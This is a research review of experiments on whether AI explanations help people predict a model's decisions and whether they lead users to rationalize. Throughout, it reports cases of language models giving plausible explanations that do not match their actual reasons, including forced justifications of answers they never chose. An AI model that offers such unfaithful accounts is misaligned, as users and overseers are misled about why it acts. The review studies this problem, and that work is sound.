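Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant and cites low income, but the real cause was the applicant's postcode. Participants then predict the model's decisions on ten altered versions of the application. The model rejects the five with a higher income and the same postcode, and approves the five with a different postcode and the same income. Participants who never saw the explanation guess, and get half right on average. Those who saw it and apply the stated reason get all ten wrong. If 80% of the participants who saw the explanation apply it and the rest guess, the group is right 10% of the time on average, so the gain is −40 percentage points.

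More generally, if readers who don't apply the reason predict as well as people who never saw it, then

gain = b × (r − a)

where b is the share of readers who apply the stated reason, r is the share of test cases in which applying it gives the right prediction, and a is accuracy without the explanation. In the example, this is 0.8 × (0 − 0.5). A more convincing explanation raises b, which helps readers if the reason is a good guide to the model and harms them if it is a bad one.

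The test measures only what people know about the model. Buçinca and colleagues showed with a proxy task that this poorly predicts how well people will make decisions with the model's help.

### Early tests

Hase and Bansal point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) that earlier tests had not compared the same examples with and without explanations. Several had also tested people on inputs that were explained to them, so an explanation could give the answer away. Even so, in a 2018 study described in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), highlighting parts of an image did not help people predict how a system would answer questions about it.

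Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an edited version of the input. They then repeated the same items with an explanation of the original output. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples, predicted outputs for new inputs, studied the examples again with explanations, and predicted again. The researchers balanced the items so that the model was wrong as often as it was right. Otherwise, participants could have scored well by working out the correct answer and assuming the model would give it.

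The study covered five kinds of explanation and collected 2,166 responses. LIME, the method behind the highlights in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, raised users' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on the census records (p = .014). Explanations that showed a similar case raised it by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test (p = .032). The other estimates ranged from a fall of 2.6 points to a rise of 7.4, and none was significant. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons by grouping the same responses both by type of data and by type of test, and chance alone would produce about one significant result among them. Practice could also have contributed to the gains, because nobody took the test twice without explanations.

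Participants rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output, on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings were a poor guide to whether the explanation had helped. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. For the census records, the range was −2.6 to +5.3 points.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the counterfactual test to explanations written by language models. In one example, GPT-4 answered that bacon sandwiches are hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about finding pork belly there, but GPT-4 gave the opposite one. The explanation misled readers about the model even though it was factually correct.

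The researchers had language models write follow-up questions for each explanation. Annotators then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. The researchers discarded about four in ten questions because the explanation implied no answer. They defined precision as the share of the remaining questions on which the model's answer matched the implied one. On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Precision did not clearly differ between explanations written before the answer and those written afterwards to justify it.

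Precision corresponds to r in the formula above. The annotators had to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant, so the study does not show how many users would choose to follow it (b). It also did not measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation (a). If they could already predict 80% of them, a precision of 80% would mean no gain.

As a check on the method, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision was 38.2% for these forced explanations, compared with 83.4% for ordinary ones. The forced explanations are rationalizations by construction, and a reader who trusted them would have predicted the model's answers less accurately than by tossing a coin. However, every forced explanation was for a wrong answer, so part of the drop may be due to the answers rather than the reasons given for them.

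Annotators also rated how plausible the explanations were. Among explanations for the same question, plausibility and precision had a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02. Disagreement among the raters does not explain this, because their ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38. Readers who preferred the more plausible explanation would therefore have been no better at predicting the model's behavior.

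### Explanations that help other models predict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable recent evidence in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested explanations by 18 language models. Each model answered questions about real records, for instance whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A predictor then saw a second real record that differed from the first in at most two features, such as the patient's age, and predicted the model's answer. Each predictor did this for 7,000 pairs of records, both with the explanation and without it, which is the baseline that Chen and colleagues had left out.

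The explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains of between 3.8 and 10.8 points. Because an accurate predictor has little room to improve, the researchers also calculated the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalized gain is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible, so a rise from 70% to 80% is a normalized gain of one third. In the study, normalized gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. They also depended on the subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Every predictor was wrong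 after about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model.

All five predictors were language models, so the study shows that the explanations contain information that helps with prediction, but not that users would find and use it. A person may skim an explanation, disbelieve it or fail to see how it applies to a new case.

### Whether people gain as much

A smaller experiment with people found hardly any gain. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanation and 63.4% with it, a normalized gain of about 5%. With roughly 700 predictions in each condition, the 95% interval for this 2-point rise is about ±5 points, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative.

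Participants' average confidence in their predictions nevertheless rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. They saw the explanations in the second phase, so familiarity with the task may account for some of the increase. But if the explanations caused most of it, they made people feel that they understood GPT-4 without making them much better at predicting it.

Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one after reading the explanation. One noted that the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic. Other participants did well because the explanation included a rule that also answered the new question.

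The researchers gave a similar task to two language models. Explanations appeared to help the models far more than they helped people, raising accuracy by about 30 points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger. But unlike people, the models could decline to guess, and the researchers scored that as a wrong prediction. In one typical condition, explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy from 47.6% to 80.7%. It guessed on 57% of the questions without explanations and 91% with them, and its guesses were right 84% and 88% of the time, respectively. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from guessing more often. This problem doesn't affect Mayne and colleagues' results, because their predictors had to answer every time.

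Researchers use models instead of people as predictors because models are cheaper, but it is unclear how well they substitute for people. In Hong and Roth's experiment, a model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, even with just two possible answers. In an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with annotators on general-knowledge questions almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Those annotators had to judge what a text implied, whereas Hong and Roth's participants could use the text however they liked. A model may therefore be a reasonable substitute for a careful reader who follows instructions, but a worse one for an ordinary user.

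### Right predictions from wrong reasons

A false rationalization can still help people predict a model's decisions if the test cases don't distinguish the stated reason from the real one. In the lending example, suppose that the test cases all have both a higher income and a different postcode. The model approves them all because of the postcode, and readers who believe the remark about income also predict approval. If 80% of readers apply the stated reason and the rest guess, the gain is now 0.8 × (1 − 0.5), or +40 points, even though the explanation is just as false as before.

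This worry is realistic because features of real cases are often correlated, as they were in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study of a bail model. Mayne and colleagues chose real records as test cases so that the changes would be natural, but a natural change can involve two related features at once.

To address the problem, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for instance). The second model had no access to how the first had reached its answer, so its explanation could match the first model's real reasons only by coincidence or because the two models reason alike.

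| Models explained | Normalized gain with own explanation | With another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The borrowed explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the gain. Models trained on similar text may weigh symptoms or incomes in similar ways, so one model's reasons would often be true of another. Any sensible account of heart disease may also help a predictor guess a competent model's answer. In either case, most of the gain does not depend on the model reporting its own process. The remaining advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points is small but statistically clear, and it is the study's best evidence that a model's explanations contain some information specific to that model.

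Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern with questions about Wikipedia passages. The predictor was a language model. Reading Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy in predicting Llama 3's next answer by 24.0 points, and its accuracy in predicting two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, about three quarters as much.

To measure rationalization in users, researchers could subtract this shared part:

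gain specific to the model = (gain with its own explanation) − (gain with another model's explanation of the same answer)

They could also choose test cases where the stated reason and the most likely alternatives lead to different predictions, as in the first set of loan applications. Neither of the experiments with human participants described above included explanations from a second model.

Conversely, a faithful explanation can fail to help users. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model's raw weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The weights describe the model perfectly, but nobody could use them to predict its next answer.

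One method that Hase and Bansal tested shows the same problem on a smaller scale. They built a classifier that labelled each film review by finding the stored example it most resembled, and showed that example as the explanation. The explanation was faithful in that the resemblance did decide the label. But readers could not see how the classifier measured resemblance. It matched "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to a review praising a first-time director, and did not identify any important words. In the forward test, these explanations changed accuracy by −2.6 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

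A faithful explanation can produce a negative gain if readers fill its gaps with the wrong facts. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks. Readers who know that pigs are omnivores will expect the model to output that pigs can use chopsticks. If the model does not class pigs as omnivores, its output will be "no", and the readers will be wrong even though the explanation was accurate.

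A gain near zero is hard to interpret. Readers may have disbelieved the explanation, failed to apply it, or applied a reason that predicted the model's answers no better than guessing. Some models also give different answers when asked the same question again, which limits how accurately anyone can predict them. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach a normalized gain of only 77.8%. A negative gain is stronger evidence, because it shows that the explanation misled people. To establish that it misled them because it was unfaithful, researchers still have to change the factor the explanation cites and see whether the model's output changes.

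### Which step changed a later step

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) first made that kind of change, then asked people about its result. Participants read part of a reasoning trace and chose which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. This design prevents them from getting credit for a false reason that happens to predict the model's behavior.

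The traces came from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, working on 15 school-level maths problems. To find out what a sentence depended on, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence and had the model generate the target sentence again. They turned off random word choice so that only the deletion could change the result. A second language model then rated how similar the new sentence was to the original on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and discarded the rest. They checked 200 of these ratings by hand and agreed with all of them.

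In symbols, if T is the text before the target sentence and T without s is the same text with sentence s deleted, then

the target depends on s if the model's next sentence after T ≠ its next sentence after (T without s)

where ≠ means a difference in meaning. The researchers did not test the sentence immediately before the target, because a model that has lost the last sentence will simply write it again.

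Each of the 50 questions offered four sentences, only one of which changed the target when deleted. As a hint, participants saw how the target would have begun without that sentence. All 80 participants were native English speakers with a university degree, and they could earn a bonus for a high score.

Participants chose the right sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Based on the variation between participants, the average has an interval of about ±2 points, so they did slightly better than guessing on these questions. People with a background in science or experience of AI scored no higher, and people who spent longer on a question were no more likely to get it right.

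Participants often agreed on a wrong answer. On half of the questions, at least 50% chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only 40% of the time. In one trace, a model works out how far someone runs in a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct option was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model started to plan the calculation instead. Another of the four options, an earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint, looks like the obvious source.

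The example also shows a limit of the measure. Deleting one copy of a fact will often have no effect, even if the model uses that fact. The original problem also gives the length of the sprint, so the model could still find it after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeats it. In another question, most participants thought that a line about sheep depended on the statement that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. But that statement appeared again just before the target, so deleting the earlier copy made no difference. Participants may have correctly identified the fact the model needed but chosen the wrong sentence.

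Participants also could not have worked out some of the correct answers from the meaning of the text. When the target was "Wait, is that right?", the correct answer was "Okay, let's see." Deleting such a phrase may change what the model writes next without changing its method or its final answer. The study therefore shows that people cannot tell from reading which sentences influence the model's next steps, which agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that language models are poor at a similar task. It does not show that people are wrong 71% of the time about why a model reached its answer.

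Participants were also right far more often for DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than for Qwen3-32B (20.9%, which is below chance). Levy and colleagues call the failure universal because nobody scored above 50%, but people may have some insight into DeepSeek-R1's traces and be misled by Qwen's. The difference could also reflect the choice of questions, since there were only about 25 for each model. Repeating the test with other kinds of problem, and with traces in which no fact appears twice, would help to separate these possibilities.

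### Finding errors in the text

People are much better at finding a mistake in a reasoning trace than at finding what influenced the trace. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning to 50 people recruited in university classes. GPT-5 produced all the traces, for arithmetic, logic and factual problems that it had answered correctly in every format. The researchers inserted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, into some traces and asked participants which step, if any, was wrong.

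In the table, a false alarm means a participant reported an error in a correct trace. The last column gives the share of inserted errors that participants attributed to the right step.

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without extended reasoning | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
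| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Almost half of the participants preferred one of the formats that planned the solution or broke the problem into parts. Participants raised the fewest false alarms and located errors best with plain step-by-step reasoning. They raised the most false alarms with the series of smaller problems, yet chose it most often as the best format for critical evaluation.

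These differences rest on few judgments, because each participant checked only one trace in each format. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would correspond to 2 and 5 mistakes in 26 correct traces, and a difference of three mistakes could easily be due to chance. Plain reasoning was also only two votes behind the favourite format. The 38-point gap in error location between plain reasoning and the planned format is too large to dismiss as chance. But plain reasoning and the series of smaller problems may be equally good for locating errors, since 95.5% and 90.5% correspond to about one and two missed errors. The materials also differed, as only the series of smaller problems and the template format included errors in factual questions.

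The researchers inserted these errors after GPT-5 had finished, so the errors had no influence on its answers, and a participant who located one learned nothing about why GPT-5 had answered as it did. Lim and colleagues say they do not treat the traces as records of the model's computation. Participants looking for errors in this way would not catch a rationalization that contains no visible mistake. They rated plain step-by-step reasoning highest for ease of understanding (4.12 out of 5) and for whether they would rely on it (4.04), so a rationalization in that format with no visible mistakes might be especially persuasive.

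Participants also picked the step that led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the six formats, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Added structure did not improve agreement, which was 0.30 for plain reasoning, 0.26 for the planned format, 0.19 for the series of smaller problems and 0.11 for the template. The researchers did not delete steps and rerun the model, so it is unknown which participants were right.

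## Whether explanations lead users to rationalize

Users can be wrong about their own reasons as well as the model's. The loan officer who used the AI's remark about unstable income to justify a snap rejection was rationalizing, even if the remark was true. Another officer might overlook an applicant's income at first, then learn about it from the remark and reject the applicant because of it. Both officers make the same decision and give the same reason, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

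### Telling rationalization from learning

Suppose that two groups of officers see the same recommendation, but only one group sees the reason for it. Let D be the share who follow the recommendation, and C the share who follow it and cite that reason as what led them to decide. Then

share citing a reason that made no difference ≥ (C with the reason − C without it) − (D with the reason − D without it)

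Without seeing the remark, 60 of 100 officers might reject the applicant, with 5 of them citing unstable income. If 65 of 100 reject the applicant after seeing it and 40 cite unstable income, the remark produced 35 extra citations but only 5 extra rejections. At least 30 officers therefore cited unstable income because of the remark but would have rejected the applicant without it. This assumes that the remark never stops anyone from rejecting the applicant or citing income.

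Some of those 30 may still have decided because of the remark, if they read it before they had formed a view. Recording their provisional decisions before they read it helps rule this out. The wording of the question also matters, because only a wrong answer to "what led you to decide?" is a rationalization. An officer asked what supports the decision can properly list a good reason they have just read.

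Researchers can also test the officers on new applicants. An officer who has learned that unstable income matters should hold it against applicants they like as well as those they dislike.

### Beliefs before and after an explanation

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) measured how explanations changed the weight people gave to each piece of information. In the first experiment, 607 people played an investment game. In each round they had 10 units of money and saw ten traits of a borrower, such as competitiveness and patience. They could keep the money or invest it, which left them with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had made their repayment decisions in an earlier study.

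Participants made decisions about ten borrowers on their own and 20 with an AI's predictions, then decided about the first ten again without help. One group also saw LIME's estimates of how much each trait had contributed to each prediction. The researchers inferred the weight participants gave each trait from their decisions rather than from their stated reasons.

Seeing predictions alone caused no significant lasting change in how participants weighted borrowers' traits. After the AI was removed, participants who had seen explanations gave competitiveness 149% more weight and patience 59% more. They had already counted competitiveness against borrowers and patience in their favour, and the explanations were consistent with both views. But the explanations also showed that agreeableness, the trait participants relied on most, hardly affected the predictions. Participants gave it 45% less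 weight while they could see the explanations, then returned to their original weighting. Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits one's beliefs, although the explanations contradicted participants' beliefs about only one trait.

The lasting change made decisions worse. Both groups started with about 60% of their decisions right, but in the final stage, people who had seen explanations were right 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who had seen only predictions. The explanation group had become especially reluctant to invest with the most competitive borrowers, who repaid about as often as the others (77.4% of the time, compared with 79.8%). Nearly four in five borrowers repaid, so investing every time would have been right more often than either group or the AI, which was right 69% of the time.

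A second experiment measured beliefs directly. The participants were 153 German property experts, who stated how many euros per square metre they thought a balcony, the city and the local share of Green voters added to an apartment's price. They then priced eight apartments, either alone, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and the contribution of each feature, calculated by a method similar to LIME called SHAP. Afterwards they stated their beliefs again. The researchers modelled the change as

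belief afterwards = a × belief before + (1 − a) × explanation

where 1 − a is the pull of the explanation. A pull of 0 means that the expert ignored it, and a pull of 1 means that the expert adopted it completely. Experts who saw explanations changed their beliefs by an average of 299 euros, compared with 165 for those who saw only predictions, and moved roughly a quarter of the way towards the explanations.

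The pull was stronger when the explanation agreed with the expert about whether a feature raised or lowered the price:

| Beliefs held with | Pull when the explanation agreed | Pull when it conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| Any confidence | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Low confidence | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| High confidence | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Experts therefore learned from explanations that contradicted them, but less than from explanations that did not. The gap was statistically significant overall and for beliefs held with high confidence, but not for those held with low confidence. It is less certain that confidence affects the size of the gap, because the intervals for high-confidence beliefs (a gap of 0.30) and low-confidence beliefs (0.11) overlap.

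Bauer and colleagues argue that a rational person following Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with their beliefs. This holds only if the person knows how reliable the AI is. Someone who is unsure has good reason to trust it less when it contradicts something they know well, and these experts had worked in the industry for nearly 14 years on average. They may have given less weight to explanations that contradicted their beliefs because of confirmation bias or sensible caution.

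The experts also applied what they had learned too widely. The explanations had linked Green voters to higher prices only in Frankfurt and Cologne. The experts then priced one more apartment, without help, in Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different market. For a district with few Green voters, their average estimate was 3,140 euros after seeing explanations and 5,141 after seeing only predictions. For a district with many, the averages were 6,092 and 4,600. This is faulty learning rather than rationalization, because the new belief changed the estimates, though it did not measurably change their accuracy.

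An AI's verdict can also change people's beliefs, apart from the reasons it gives. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) recorded people's beliefs about health-related statements before and after AI advice. Advice with a bad explanation changed beliefs as much as advice with no explanation. Better explanations persuaded people somewhat more, but receiving any advice had a much larger effect. Both of Bauer's experiments controlled for this by giving one group unexplained advice.

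### Bias that outlasts the advice

Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, tested whether people adopt an AI's bias when it comes with respectable reasons. Participants acted as hiring managers and chose between two candidates at a time, first for 20 pairs alone, then for 20 with an AI's recommendations, then for 20 more alone. When a pair contained a man and a woman, some participants always saw the AI recommend the man, and others always saw it recommend the woman. Some participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would have altered the AI's recommendation, such as a higher education score for the other candidate.

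These explanations were rationalizations because gender alone determined the recommendation, and a program then justified it with a qualification on which the rejected candidate scored lower.

When two candidates had equal total scores, participants followed the recommendation about 70% of the time. This rate did not differ significantly between those who saw explanations and those who did not. Only eight of the 294 participants mentioned any systematic bias when asked whether they had noticed anything about the AI. The question was optional and general, so others may have noticed a bias without reporting it.

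To see whether the bias lasted, the researchers calculated

bias shift = (preference for men after using the AI) − (preference for men before)

Participants' own choices moved towards the gender the AI had favoured when there were no explanations, but away from it when there were. The difference was significant (p = .003), and Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations made people sense the bias and overcorrect.

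The evidence for this reversal is weak. The analysis used only pairs with equal total scores, which left 130 participants, or just over 30 per group. Judging by the reported spread of score differences, a typical participant saw only one or two such pairs in each phase, so each person's bias score depends on very few choices. The researchers also report no test of whether the shift in either direction differed from zero. Another team would need to replicate the result before designers could rely on explanations to counteract bias.

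Participants never gave reasons for their choices, so the experiment cannot show whether they used the AI's reasons as cover for a preference about gender. One way to find out would be to ask for reasons and then check whether people apply them evenly:

consistency gap = (share choosing the better-educated candidate when that is a man) − (share doing so when that is a woman)

If education drives the choices of people who cite it, their gap should be close to zero. A large gap would suggest that they cite education when it favours the candidate they already prefer. Comparing the gap among people who saw the AI's explanations with the gap among people who did not would show whether the explanations contributed to it.

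### Avoiding reasons that would be inconvenient

People can also protect a conclusion by avoiding information that might count against it. Chan (2026) tested whether money encourages this in *Preference for Explainable AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. Participants acted as loan officers and decided whether a private US lender would approve real $10,000 loans. They saw two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had classed as high risk. Chan planned to recruit 2,500 participants through an online platform, according to the study's 2025 registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, so most were probably not professional lenders.

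Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports that some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar if the loan was repaid. Participants could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and whether to see an explanation of it. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation.

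Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, so a general reluctance to read would not explain the avoidance. The difference in avoidance almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details. When explanations showed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, people were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the borrowers equally. This could cost them their bonus, which gave them a reason to avoid the explanation.

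Chan describes the avoidance as consistent with willful ignorance. An officer who never opens the explanation can keep believing that the decision was purely about risk. The experiment did not ask participants for their reasons, so it shows that some people avoid inconvenient explanations, but it does not show whether they then rationalize. The incentive's effect was also modest, at about one person in 11.

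A second experiment found an innocent cause of low interest in explanations, which is that people fail to work out how useful one would be. Participants judged a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. They stated what they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap was the cause. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because they now knew to discount the label if the gap had caused it. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers guided them through the logic.

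Researchers cannot tell from a log of unopened explanations which people wanted to avoid a reason and which did not see its use. Chan could separate the two groups because the experiment randomly assigned incentives and varied what the explanation might reveal.

### Logs of what users read

Researchers can also use logs to check whether users had time to take in a reason before deciding. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. The analysis covers 283 participants, who each judged 15 students, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The AI was right in 73% of cases. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw the importance of each factor as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

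The researchers logged the time between the AI's suggestion and the participant's final answer, which measures reading only indirectly. This time was under five seconds in 44.8% of cases. Participants took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed.

In a later round, the researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation for participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the hidden instruction. Some may have read it and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. The instruction also appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer and people had little reason to read on. The 87% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people ignore explanations in general.

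In a study by Spillner and colleagues, participants switched to the AI's answer 42.9% of the time when it disagreed with them. Among people without experience of AI, the odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with text explanations as with no explanation (interval 2.0 to 21.7). That would correspond to a rise from 30% to about 74%, for example. The effect was much smaller for people with experience of AI. The groups that saw text and bar charts also took part in a later round with a different AI, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference.

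Such logs would be more useful alongside participants' stated reasons, which this study did not collect. If someone chooses an answer in two seconds and later cites a detail from the end of a long text, that detail probably did not lead them to the answer. Researchers could record the order of events more precisely by putting the explanation behind a button, but this might make people more aware of the explanation and change how they read.

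### Asking for reasons after a swap

In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly replace the option that someone chose and ask why they chose it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and then asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps that they said afterwards they had noticed, the share was at most 26%.

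Participants defended the swapped faces with as much detail, emotion and certainty as the faces they had chosen. Some cited features that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so those reasons cannot have produced the choice. Others cited something true only of the original face, and many reasons could have applied to either. The first kind of answer shows that a particular person misreported their reasons, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's stockings experiment could show only that shoppers had done so as a group.

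The effect also occurs with tastes and smells. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) swapped jams and teas after people had tasted or smelled them, and participants detected no more than a third of the swaps.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to AI-written text. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and sometimes had to justify their choice. In four of each person's comparisons, the justification page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

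Participants who did not object may still have noticed the swap. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the answer was not the one they had chosen, so criticism of the answer did not count. Nine people who had never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Many participants may also have had no strong preference to begin with, since their choices matched the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time.

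To adapt the method to explanation interfaces, researchers could ask participants to choose between two loan applicants and then present the rejected applicant as their choice. Half of the participants would also see an AI's reasons for preferring that applicant. The measure would be

confabulation rate = (swaps after which the user cites something true only of the rejected option) / (all swaps)

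If participants defend decisions they never made more often when they see the AI's reasons, that would show that the reasons help them do so. Researchers should then ask participants directly whether they had chosen this applicant, to separate those who didn't notice the switch from those who were too polite to object. Researchers must also reveal the deception afterwards.

Researchers can avoid the deception by comparing people's stated reasons with their behaviour. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people named urgency as their main reason for wanting AI help with an email, but urgency did not predict which emails they wanted help with. The researchers suggest that people gave reasons that sounded professional. A study of explanations could combine this comparison with Bauer's method. It would estimate from people's decisions how much each factor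 mattered, ask them how much they think it mattered, and test whether an AI's explanation widens the gap between the two.

Having to give reasons may change what people decide. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes an experiment that can measure this effect. 130 students each accepted or rejected eight AI suggestions about their writing, and half of the students had to justify each decision.

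### Rating understanding before and after a test

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to overestimate how well they can explain the way something works. Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002 by asking people to rate their understanding of devices such as sewing machines before and after writing out how the devices worked. The second ratings were lower. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, note that adults judge their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately. Chromik and colleagues applied the idea to AI in 2021 and found that non-technical users felt they understood a model less well after being tested on it.

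For an explanation interface, the test could be to predict the model's output for new inputs. The measure is then

illusion = (self-rated understanding before the test) − (self-rated understanding after it)

A hard test may lower anyone's rating of their own understanding, so researchers should compare how far ratings fall among people who saw explanations and people who saw only outputs. A larger fall in the explanation group would show that explanations had made people overestimate their understanding. It would not show that people had adopted the AI's reasons as their own. To test that, researchers would need a record of people's reasons for their decisions.

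Asking users for their reasons may do little to correct an illusion of understanding. Kling, in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, quotes a study by Fernbach and colleagues in which people explained in detail how political policies work. They became less sure that they understood the policies and more moderate in their views. People who instead listed their reasons for supporting or opposing a policy showed neither effect. If the same applies to AI advice, users asked to justify a decision could repeat the AI's reasons and feel as well informed as before, while users asked to explain how those reasons lead to the decision might discover that they cannot.

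## Studies with professionals and records of real use

Most participants in the experiments above were students or people recruited online, who knew little about the task and had little to lose from a mistake. Professionals might see through a rationalization that convinces a novice. People who use a chatbot for their own purposes might check its answers either more or less carefully than study participants do.

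### Reasons for rejecting a proposal

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social enterprises, rejects about half of its applications before outside judges see them. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could help with this screening. They had 228 people make 3,002 pass-or-fail decisions on 48 applications to a 2024 competition on health equity. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no recommendations, GPT-4's recommendations alone, and the same recommendations with written reasons. A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each application.

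The table shows how often people's decisions matched GPT-4's recommendations. People in the first column could not see the recommendations, so their figures show how often they would have agreed anyway.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No recommendation shown | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |

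Most of the change came from the recommendation itself. When GPT-4 recommended rejection, showing the recommendation alone raised agreement by about 22 percentage points, and including the reasons raised it by about 5 more. Each condition had roughly 590 decisions on these applications, so the 95% interval for the 5-point difference is about ±6 points.

The reasons had a clearer effect when GPT-4 rejected an application on a matter of judgment, such as whether it was good enough to send to an outside reviewer. Screeners followed these recommendations 12 percentage points more often with reasons than without. When GPT-4 rejected an application on a matter of fact, such as the lack of a prototype, the reasons made no significant difference. Screeners could check a fact in the application but had no similar way to check a judgment about quality.

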